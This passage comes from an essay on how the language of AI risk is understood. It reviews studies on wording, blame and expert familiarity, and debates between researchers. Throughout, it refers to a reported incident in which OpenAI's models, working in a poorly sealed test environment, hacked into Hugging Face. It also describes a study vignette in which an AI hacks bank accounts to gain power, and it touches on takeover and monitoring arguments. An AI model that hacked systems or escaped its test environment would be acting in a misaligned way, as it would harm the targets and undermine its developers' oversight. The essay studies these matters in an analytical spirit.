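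Opinions about remedies changed little. The differences in support for redesigning the street could easily be due to chance, although von Schneidemesser and Caviola write that more precise language can increase support for safety policies. Support for more police checks rose from 65.4 percent with the first version to 70.9 percent with the third, and support for a campaign to teach pedestrians to cross safely fell from 52.5 to 47.6 percent. Rewording alone had no statistically significant effect on support for either measure.

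An American experiment by Goddard and colleagues (2019), which has since been repeated, had 999 participants, according to Gizmodo. Two of the researchers worked at Rutgers University, and a Rutgers article, *Research* (Hannigan 2021), describes the results. People who read a standard report of a driver hitting a pedestrian tended to blame the pedestrian, but those who read a version that said "crash" and focused on the driver were much less likely to. When the researchers added crash statistics and a description of the road, readers blamed the road more and were more supportive of lower speed limits and redesigned streets. However, the standard report also mentioned that the pedestrian was wearing dark clothing, which made him harder to see, so wording alone may not explain the difference in blame.

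Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word "accident". The second and third German versions still contained it further down, in compounds such as *Unfallstelle* (accident site), and the researchers asked all the participants who was responsible for "the accident". Most of the difference in blame may have come from the subject of the sentence. If the German result carries over to AI, "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face" should lead readers to blame OpenAI slightly more than "Hugging Face suffered a breach" does, whether or not the word "accident" appears.

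### The word by itself

*Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?* (Girasek, 2023) reviews eleven studies from seven countries, carried out between 1979 and 2012. In two of them, researchers isolated the effect of the word by swapping "accident" for "injury" when they asked whether people could prevent such events, and the swap made no difference to the answers. Across the studies, between 56 and 89 percent of respondents thought that injuries were preventable, even though the questions said "accident". Girasek concludes that safety campaigners' objections to the word rest "more upon conviction than evidence".

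That is a good answer to the fear that "accident" makes people fatalistic. It doesn't answer Krueger, because someone can be able to prevent a harm without deserving blame for it. For example, nobody blames a woman for a burglary that happened while she was out, even though she could have prevented it by never leaving the house.

For *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999), Girasek surveyed 943 American adults by telephone. Only 4 percent thought people cause accidents on purpose, and 83 percent associated accidents with preventability, but 71 percent thought nobody could predict them.

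The first figure is the best available evidence for Sharkey's main argument, that newcomers who hear "accident" understand at once that the danger involves no malice. The last figure supports Krueger's complaint that the word makes a disaster sound unpredictable. It also means that an engineer who follows Leveson's definition, in which accidents are "not necessarily unexpected", will give most listeners the wrong idea unless she explains it. Some of the 71 percent may have meant only that nobody can say which driver will crash tomorrow, even if we know that somebody will. The survey is also 27 years old and was about injuries, so it can't establish what people would think about accidents at an AI laboratory.

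### Human-like language

Critics of language that describes AI as human-like are right that it is common and has been spreading. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measured it with software that estimates whether the words around an AI system's name suggest a person or a thing. The score rose steadily across 15 years of research papers, and papers about language models had the highest scores. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extends the measurements to newer papers. In January 2023, just over 40 percent of abstracts that mentioned large language models had at least one sentence that treated a technology more like a person than a thing. By December 2024, 48 percent did. Some of the high-scoring verbs are standard in writing about language models, so many of these sentences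 may not mislead anybody.

The critics have much less evidence for their claims about how such language affects readers. The most direct test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of these readers got a version with human-like wording. For example, it said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

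People's views changed by about the same amount whichever version they read. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect of wording with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including how much responsibility people assign to developers when AI does harm and whether they expect humans to lose control of AI. The result for the other measure, whether people think AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

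To check whether a few pages of reading could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people openly alarming articles, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. This group became much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change). They also used more human-like language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Human-like wording in the neutral articles had no clear effect of that kind.

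The finding about losing control is less certain than it looks, because even the alarming articles, which explicitly warned of catastrophe, had no clear effect on that measure. The questions may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of a few verbs, although the group that read the warning was also fairly small. For the articles about language models alone, the results on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive. None of the neutral articles described an incident in which an AI system did something its makers hadn't wanted, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a headline about rogue agents. Hou and colleagues add that small effects might build up over years of reading, or matter because so many people read about AI.

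An earlier paper, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. The 954 participants saw eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two drones. One product in each pair, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. When participants were asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one with the human-like description 51 percent of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance.

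Human-like wording made recommendation systems and personal assistants more attractive, but in the first of two rounds it made drones less attractive. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would appear by chance. Participants also had to choose between two products even if they trusted neither, and some said they had picked whichever would do less damage if it failed. One preferred a lorry to a driverless passenger vehicle because they thought AI should move goods before it moves people. Reasons like these could easily hide a small effect of wording.

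Bender was one of the researchers, and she and Inie still recommend avoiding human-like language. Neither had an obvious motive to find that such language makes so little difference, so the result is easier to believe.

### Who gets the blame

Kenney and Crawford worry that human-like language about AI shifts blame from companies to their software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people assign blame when an AI system does harm, but they varied the events in the story rather than the wording used to describe them.

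In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do this by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 and the user 45. They also thought the AI was better placed to foresee the harm.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, blame ratings averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user's goal was innocent and the AI chose a criminal method, the AI's blame rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal because it had worked out that money would increase its influence, but this power-seeking motive hardly changed the ratings.

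People readily blame software, at least when a story says that it made the decision. But when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm too. Adding the developer reduced the causal role they gave the user, but not the one they gave the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could hold the AI responsible without lowering the developer's rating. The German crash study didn't allow this, because the shares had to add up to 100 percent.

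This suggests that a journalist who wants readers to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in should say what OpenAI did. Removing human-like verbs may matter much less. But Carro and Lagnado didn't test that directly, and readers might still blame a company less after reading a headline about its "rogue" models.

### "AI" and "computer program"

Luccioni and LaCroix think the term "AI" itself misleads people. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) compared it with nine other terms that researchers had used for systems that make decisions or help people make them. Each of the 397 participants saw one term, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "computer program", and was told nothing else about the system.

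The term had a considerable effect, explaining 18 percent of the variation in how capable people thought the system was and 14 percent of the variation in how easily they thought humans could control it. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than an "algorithm" or an "automated system", and more like a person than most of the other terms. They also thought it was harder to control than a "computer", a "computer program" or, surprisingly, a "robot". So the term affects how people imagine a system, at least if they know nothing else about it.

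The effect was less consistent when people had something more definite to judge. The same participants rated whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term used for the system made no significant difference to their ratings. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led participants to read every term as little more than "not a human".

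In a second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace where either a human manager or a system given one of six names assigned maintenance jobs or evaluated call-centre staff. Overall, people trusted decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than the same decisions by "artificial intelligence", and thought them fairer. But their answers to a longer set of questions about the justice of the procedure did not differ in this way. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning jobs.

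A neutral replacement for "AI" may therefore be hard to find, because a new term may make people more trusting in one setting and more suspicious in another. For the same reason, the White House may not be able to predict how "Super Intelligence" will affect public opinion. Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed. Most people have since had much more experience of AI, so they may now infer less from the name alone.

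### Stories about catastrophe

Another common criticism is that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. Stories about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

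That is strong evidence against the criticism as it applies to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like language, points out that this evidence doesn't show what happens to institutions. A reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a funding body that spends its budget on one has less for the other, so critics could still be right about institutions.

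But worrying people about catastrophe may not get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing the public in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective. The test compared topics, so it doesn't show that a better phrase than "existential risk" would have helped. It does suggest that Bob would have had trouble recruiting Alice even if she had understood him immediately.

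An argument for AI safety rules might be more persuasive if it starts with something that has already happened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, tested messages in July and August 2026 on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. All of these groups responded well to an argument for safety rules that began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Sharkey had recommended much the same order in 2017, with the flash crash in place of Hugging Face. Because these were focus groups and not a randomized trial, the results can't show whether the order mattered or whether the break-in alone would have been just as persuasive.

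### Labels that nobody seems to have compared

There seems to be no published trial comparing what readers conclude when the same AI incident is called an "accident", "misalignment", "loss of control" or "rogue AI". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that researchers still need to establish what role human-like framing plays in fears about the future. Krueger, Sharkey, Ahmed and Cools have all predicted how such words affect readers, but their predictions are still largely guesses.

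Researchers could easily test the effect of labels by giving participants the same short account of the Hugging Face break-in and changing only the label. They could ask whether anyone intended the harm, whether OpenAI could have foreseen it, how serious it was, and how much blame OpenAI and its models each deserve. A second group should see only a headline, because many people read no further and because Langer and colleagues found large differences when people had only a name to judge by. The existing results suggest that labels would matter most to this second group. OpenAI's actions would probably influence people who read the account more than the label would.

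The choice of participants would matter too. Nearly all the people in these experiments were members of the public, and most read something once for a small payment. Bob's warning also has to reach officials, journalists and machine learning researchers, who may read about AI every day and already have their own meanings for many of the words he uses.

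## Why researchers and outside audiences misread each other

Definitions can't do much about some misunderstandings. Even if Bob and Alice agreed on what every word in his warning meant, he might still skip a step that seemed obvious to him, and she might still think he was describing a film or advertising a product.

### Overestimating one's own clarity

People tend to overestimate how well others can see what is in their minds, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. *The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) presented three sets of studies of it, and You Are Not So Smart's *The Illusion of Transparency* (2010) describes several of them. In one study, Cornell students answered questions aloud after reading a card that told them whether to lie. About half of the liars thought the audience had caught them, but it had caught only about a quarter. Guessing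 would have caught a fifth, since one person in five was lying. In another study, students tried to hide their disgust while tasting drinks, some of which were foul. They expected about half of the people who watched them on video to notice, but only about a third did.

Gilovich and colleagues think people start from their own experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it. In 2003 Savitsky and Gilovich told some nervous public speakers about this illusion of transparency. Those speakers felt calmer, and their audiences found them more composed. Learning about the illusion would probably help Bob less, because he needs Alice to see more, while the speakers were glad that their audience could see so little.

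Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment at Stanford is closer to his situation, because her participants wanted others to understand them. They tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while hearing the tune in their heads, and a listener who heard only the taps tried to name it. According to Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*, the tappers predicted that listeners would identify half of the songs, but listeners identified only three of 120.

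Tapping is a very poor way to communicate a song, so the gap in conversation is probably smaller. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested ambiguous sentences instead, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle." Speakers saw a picture showing who was on the bicycle and tried to make this clear by how they said the sentence. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Illusion of Transparency* (Read the Sequences), speakers thought listeners had understood 72 percent of the time, but listeners had understood only 61 percent of the time. Speakers failed to notice 46 percent of the misunderstandings.

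Other participants overheard the speakers and knew what they meant. They expected listeners to understand 56 percent of the time, which was slightly too pessimistic. So knowing the intended meaning wasn't enough to make people overconfident. The speakers' overconfidence seems to have come from trying to communicate it. If the same holds for written arguments, a researcher can better judge whether an article is clear by asking a colleague, even one who already knows the subject.

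Yudkowsky also describes an experiment by Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly with an obsolete idiom, "the goose hangs high". One group learned that it meant the future looks good, and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought someone who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning it had just learned. An AI researcher who has used "alignment" in one sense for ten years may find it even harder to imagine how a stranger would understand the word.

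People who share a vocabulary can still misread each other. Keysar also took part in a study of hospital interns handing over their patients. For 60 percent of the patients, the departing intern and the intern taking over had different views of which information was most important. The interns had similar training and used the same medical terms, and they thought the handovers had gone well.

Listeners are overconfident too. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* discusses an experiment in which Chinese listeners chose the meaning of an ambiguous phrase from four options. They were right 44 percent of the time but thought they were right 85 percent of the time. The speakers also overestimated their success, by 26 percentage points. Speakers and listeners who are this confident have little reason to ask each other questions.

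The way a language sounds can make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a distant variety of Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers made the opposite mistake. Perhaps something similar happens with familiar and unfamiliar words in one language. Alice can tell that she would have to look up "instrumental convergence", but she thinks she already knows what "goal" and "accident" mean. This is only a guess, since the experiments weren't about AI, but it counts against the usual advice that replacing jargon with everyday words always makes a warning clearer.

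### Arguments with several unfamiliar steps

In 2007 Yudkowsky suggested that explanations also fail because people underestimate "inferential distance", the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to show. He suggested that we expect this distance to be short because our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they might want water. There, anyone who made a claim without obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot, and Yudkowsky thinks we still react to strange claims as if this were true.

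His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, who has learned from the history of science to take simplicity seriously. Someone without that education may find the argument mildly interesting and wonder why the biologist puts so much weight on it, and the biologist then decides that the public is stupid.

The story about the oasis is speculation, but Yudkowsky's practical advice doesn't depend on it. He says that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Bob's warning, for instance, needs roughly these steps:

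1. Developers train modern AI systems and don't write out their behaviour line by line, so they can't simply read the program to see what it will do.
2. Training sometimes produces a system that does something its developers didn't want.
3. A system that persistently pursues almost any outcome has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
4. A capable enough system might succeed.
5. The damage could then be enormous.

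When Bob mentioned instrumental convergence to Alice, he started at the third step of an argument, and she hadn't heard the first two. Even if he had defined the term perfectly, she would still have wondered why anyone would build such a machine.

Speakers can also use inferential distance as an excuse, assuming that everyone who disagrees has failed to follow the argument. But Alice could follow all five steps of Bob's argument and still think it is probably wrong. If she gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, she gives the whole argument a chance of about 33 percent. She might still think his conclusion could be true for other reasons.

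Alice also has a good reason not to accept a long argument on trust. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people who believe claims they can't follow will be easily fooled by nonsense. Bob can check whether Alice followed the argument by asking her to explain it back to him. If she leaves out the second step, he should go over it again. If she includes every step, he needs better evidence.

### Film robots and human villains

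Listeners who miss some steps of an argument often fill the gap with a story they already know. Byrnes explained in this way why some listeners kept mistaking accident risk for misuse. He wrote that they see deliberate killing as something that could really happen, but regard an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes as "weird sci-fi stuff".

If Byrnes is right, some of these listeners misread him out of charity. He seems sensible to them, and they think a sensible person wouldn't worry about the plot of a film, so they assume he means terrorists rather than robots. Films could therefore mislead even people who never took them seriously. Beginning with "this isn't like the *Terminator* films" may also be a bad idea, because someone who was already thinking of terrorists will take it as confirmation.

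The film version also affects how people argue against the warning. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a reader told Platformer's columnist that the model was "not sentient" and had been trained on "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Neither point contradicts the claim that OpenAI had lost control of its models. The columnist agreed that today's models aren't sentient in the way people are, but said a company under attack would hardly care. The columnist also thought that if models do learn to act out the stories in their training data, that is a reason to worry more.

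Newspapers can strengthen the association. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, thinks AI companies benefit when they present a model as "almost this living being". He said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that this works because "journalists are on deadline, they have to be fast", and may repeat a press release's framing without questioning it. That is plausible, but he was describing how the press works, and we can't infer from it how many readers came away thinking of a film.

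### What AI experts know about the warning

Many AI experts have had little contact with the research behind the warning, so they may also need films to make sense of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had professional experience of machine learning or had published research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent on AI safety. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each term or had *only* heard of it.

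| Term | Rough meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency to seek the same useful things, such as self-preservation, whatever the final goal | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
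| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the available data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on their neighbours | 41% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning, so these experts didn't know all the vocabulary of their own field either. The figure for instrumental convergence is still striking, given how much of the usual argument depends on the idea. (The survey's abstract gives 21 percent as the proportion who had heard of it, but according to the detailed results that is the proportion who knew it fairly well or better.)

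Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but some may have known the idea, since 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems. This agreement is hard to interpret, because "spontaneously emerge" sounds more like an instinct than like the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot. A researcher who accepts Russell's argument might therefore reject Field's statement.

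Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two outlooks. People with the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. People with the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group also tended to want powerful AI sooner and to know fewer AI safety terms.

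Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Some of the survey figures fit this. Only 15 percent of respondents who knew about scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the first group had fewer than 30 people, and they may have learned the term because they were already worried. The survey also included safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They know the terms and worry about catastrophe, so including them would produce some correlation even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind.

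The survey also contained a small test of Field's explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, such as an extract in which Stuart Russell explains the worry about alignment, or a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed. The reading took under five minutes and only 87 people completed that part of the survey, so this is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument.

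Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and the published answers contradicted one another. One respondent named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, while another named the tendency to rule catastrophe out as impossible. A third named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", which 35 percent of the sample held. Others complained that people expect AI to become conscious and attack humanity, as in films, or that they blame "rogue AI" for slow, structural dangers. One thought people wrongly assume that the warnings are only about language models.

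Field published a selection of answers without counting them, so readers can't tell which complaint was most common. The answers do show why a journalist who asks an AI expert to correct the public's mistakes may be told something that another expert considers a mistake. The experts agreed on more than these answers suggest. About 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. Some must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because people can exaggerate a real danger.

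Experts may also approach AI risk differently. Field borrows the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. Engineers look at the problems current systems have and ask which will get worse. Philosophers imagine a very advanced system and reason about what it would do, even if they don't know how anyone would build it. An engineer may therefore mistake a thought experiment for a bad description of today's software. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* similarly argues that people who debate AI policy often hold unstated beliefs about how powerful AI will become, so each side's proposals seem senseless to the other.

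### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

People who study how AI might do harm are also divided among themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They searched more than 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, only 9.5 percent of which contained keywords from both lists. Of the collaborations between authors, 83.1 percent stayed within safety or within ethics.

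The separation is real, though less complete than that percentage suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors, in which one person has written with a second, who has written with a third, and so on. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

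Co-authors have to agree on every sentence they publish, so they may discover that they use a word differently. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, although they can still read and understand each other's work without doing so. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a problem of control, whereas ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the system serves. If a system harms people, safety researchers will suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers will look for older inequalities that the system has reproduced. With a clear definition of "alignment", each group would know what the other was studying, but neither would take up the other's subject as a result.

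Some outsiders don't notice that AI safety and AI ethics researchers are two groups, and many in both would be surprised to be placed on the same side. Second Thoughts quotes a passage in which the investor Marc Andreessen lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among the names of a single long campaign against technology.

### Warnings that sound like advertisements

When a company says its own product is dangerous, some people take it as a boast. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, a Bluesky user told Platformer's columnist that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The user reasoned that a company dependent on investors had announced that it owned something secret and extremely powerful.

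Some security professionals were suspicious too. Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker and security expert, told Straight Arrow that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, said that "both companies look great". OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while looking responsible, and Hugging Face could look like a champion of openness.

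These critics didn't deny that the break-in had happened. Hutchins thought the important point was that OpenAI had been "completely reckless", with weakened safeguards, a badly sealed test environment and too little monitoring. Krueger expects similar recklessness from AI developers in general. "It's marketing" can therefore mean either that a company described a real failure in a flattering way or that it exaggerated or invented the failure. Bob can accept the first claim without changing his warning, but if the second were true, he would lose one of his best examples.

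Platformer's columnist calls the idea that the incident was a stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI's models hacked one of its partners, OpenAI took days to notice, and the police became involved. The column allows that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubts that this is worth a reputation for models that may attack other companies. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion publicly before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, so it can't have been helping with OpenAI's publicity at that stage.

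The columnist compares the accusation to the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, which, unlike climate scientists, sells the thing it warns about. A company's financial interest is a good reason to distrust its claims when nobody else can check them, but a much weaker one once an independent company has found the damage on its own computers. If a financial interest were always enough to dismiss a claim, one could also dismiss the column, which discloses that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic.

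A suspicious reader can usually find a motive for whatever a company says. OpenAI might exaggerate a danger to impress investors, or play it down to avoid lawsuits and regulation. Klingebiel thinks the disclosure was "very good storytelling", but he also blames the backlash against AI on executives who keep telling people that it is powerful and dangerous and will take their jobs. If he is right about the backlash, such warnings don't work well as advertising.

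The warning is also older than the companies that now repeat it. Minsky wrote about the danger in 1984, so OpenAI's wish to attract investors can't explain why he raised it. He may still have been wrong, but a company's later use of his argument doesn't weaken it.

People who take the danger seriously can misjudge suspicious listeners in return. The column in Platformer calls its critics "AI denialists" and describes their arguments as invitations to stop thinking. This may be fair to the people who dismissed the news, but Hutchins was suspicious of OpenAI and had thought about the incident in detail. If Alice asks Bob who profits from his warning, he may assume that she hasn't understood it and explain instrumental convergence again, when she would probably rather hear the warning from someone who doesn't profit from it.

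## What disagreement remains when the words are replaced

In the thread about "accident" and "misuse", Byrnes put a version of the substitution test to Krueger. He asked Krueger to imagine a browser extension that replaced every "accident" with a long phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI's code did not specifically intend or want, and asked whether he would still object to the articles he was complaining about. Byrnes couldn't tell how much of the argument was about the word and how much was about how a disaster would happen.

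Krueger said he would still object, partly because he thought people who write "accident" often reason as if it meant something stricter, such as a result nobody could foresee. The extension would then give their articles a meaning they hadn't been using. This is a fair warning about the test, because only the writer can say whether the new phrase is what they meant.

His other objection would apply whatever word people used. Even the long phrase assumes there is a single thing called "the AGI code" for somebody to run, and Krueger thought this left out many possible disasters. He gave no example, but one can imagine hundreds of companies' systems trading and negotiating with each other until people can no longer steer the result. No single program would have caused the harm, so asking what any one program's operators had wanted wouldn't help much.

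They then discussed what researchers should do. Byrnes had posted a chart that mentioned a "manual", meaning a technical plan for building AGI that does what people want. Krueger found the chart misleading because people could instead agree never to build AGI. He thought such an agreement would be easier to coordinate than one to wait until AGI was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put AGI off forever, so he thought somebody would eventually need the manual. Krueger also thought a permanent halt unlikely, but he called the manual "incredibly ambitious" and wanted more researchers to aim for something more moderate.

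The dispute was therefore partly verbal. Byrnes and Krueger could end their argument over what "accident" suggests by using another word. They would still disagree about whether to worry mainly about systems doing things their makers never wanted, or about competition and carelessness among the people who build them.

### Garfinkel on "fuzzy, abstract concepts"

Krueger thinks that a bad word misleads people about a real danger. Other critics make the more serious charge that the arguments that the danger exists depend on vague words.

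Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance at Oxford, complained in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, that most arguments for existential accidents relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals". ("Optimization power" is roughly a system's ability to push the world towards some outcomes and away from others.) He wasn't hostile to the field, and was speaking to effective altruists, many of whom were considering careers in AI safety. He thought that abstract concepts and stories about paperclip factories provided some evidence, but that nobody knew how much.

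He also had more concrete objections:

- The stories usually have one system suddenly become far more capable than every other system and every human, and he saw no clear reason to expect such a jump.
- In the stories, researchers build a very capable system and then give it a goal. In machine learning, they usually start with a goal or some kind of feedback, and the system becomes capable as it trains.
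- The stories assume that human preferences are too subtle to write down, so a machine will get them wrong. But machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either.

Some writers argue that most possible AI designs would be dangerous, so we will probably build a dangerous one. Ben Garfinkel replied to this argument in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so we need to know whether the process that produces AI systems tends to favour harmless ones.

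None of these objections depends on a vague word, so people can argue about them using evidence. The helicopter objection seems the weakest today, because a system can learn a subtle behaviour in training and still do something else when conditions change, like the agent that kept running to where the coin used to be. His doubts about sudden jumps have held up better. He told 80,000 Hours that if progress is gradual, relatively competent systems should "mess up" in less destructive ways before anyone builds one that could destroy the world. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description and supports his view that there will be warnings, but it also makes the failure itself seem less hypothetical.

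Garfinkel said his concerns weren't meant to be decisive, and he still ranked AI safety among the most promising fields to work in. He mainly objected that people were staking so much money and so many careers on arguments nobody had examined closely.

### Turner on suggestive names

The AI researcher Alex Turner goes further than Garfinkel. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he applies McDermott's old complaint about programs called UNDERSTAND to the vocabulary of AI safety. He lists about 20 suspect terms, including "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "reward", and writes that the argument for accidental catastrophe rests largely on "subtle word games".

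"Reward" is probably his best example. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software scores what a model does, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, which makes it sound like something the model enjoys. This makes it easy to argue that a model trained to maximize reward will want reward, and may seize the computer that assigns it. The conclusion no longer seems to follow if we call the reward "the number that training uses to adjust the model". Similarly, a farmer who breeds cows for milk yield gets cows that produce a lot of milk but don't care about the yield.

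Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that hardly anyone disputed that such terms were suggestive. He disputed the larger claim that the case for accident risk depends on them, and pointed out that evidence that the words mislead isn't evidence for that claim. He thought many arguments for accident risk were poor, but he attributed this to sloppy reasoning or bad predictions about how AI would behave, not to the terminology.

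They tested this on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that ordinary training methods could produce a system that takes power from humans. Turner thought she relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it she would have less reason to expect a trained system to pursue one long-term goal rather than another. Greenblatt answered that one could replace "reward" with a phrase for whatever reinforced the model's behaviour in training, and the argument "would stand totally fine". His own objection was that developers could train a second copy of the model to recognize bad actions and use it to monitor the first. He thought that even such basic precautions might prevent a takeover.

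Greenblatt had the stronger argument in this exchange, because his objection is a prediction that engineers can test. Turner also told him that the essay wasn't meant to support the remark about word games, which was a separate belief. But there is some evidence for Turner's narrower complaint. He says he decided that people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their words, and he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to these word games. One commenter suggested objecting to a term only when somebody uses it to reach a wrong conclusion. That seems a sensible rule among experts, but it is less helpful to newcomers, who may not notice the wrong conclusion.

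### Vague arguments and badly explained ones

A reader who can't follow an argument may not know whether it is vague or just badly explained. It usually helps to ask the author to restate it without the difficult word. If the argument was only badly explained, the restatement will be definite and will support the conclusion as well as the original did. If the argument is vague, there may be several possible restatements, none of which supports the whole argument. Grace found something like this when she examined "goal-directed". The kind of system companies have reason to build may not be the kind that would be catastrophic.

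Sceptics can explain themselves badly too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's widely read essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Some readers took "normal" to mean that AI would be mundane or its effects easy to predict. Others warmed to the argument when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, as though the essay had predicted that progress would stall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that they expect slow effects even if the technology improves rapidly, because organizations and laws adapt slowly. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

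A better title would have helped Narayanan and Kapoor's readers, but an author who had never decided what "goal-directed" meant would have to do more research before a new title could help.

### Eight weeks of argument

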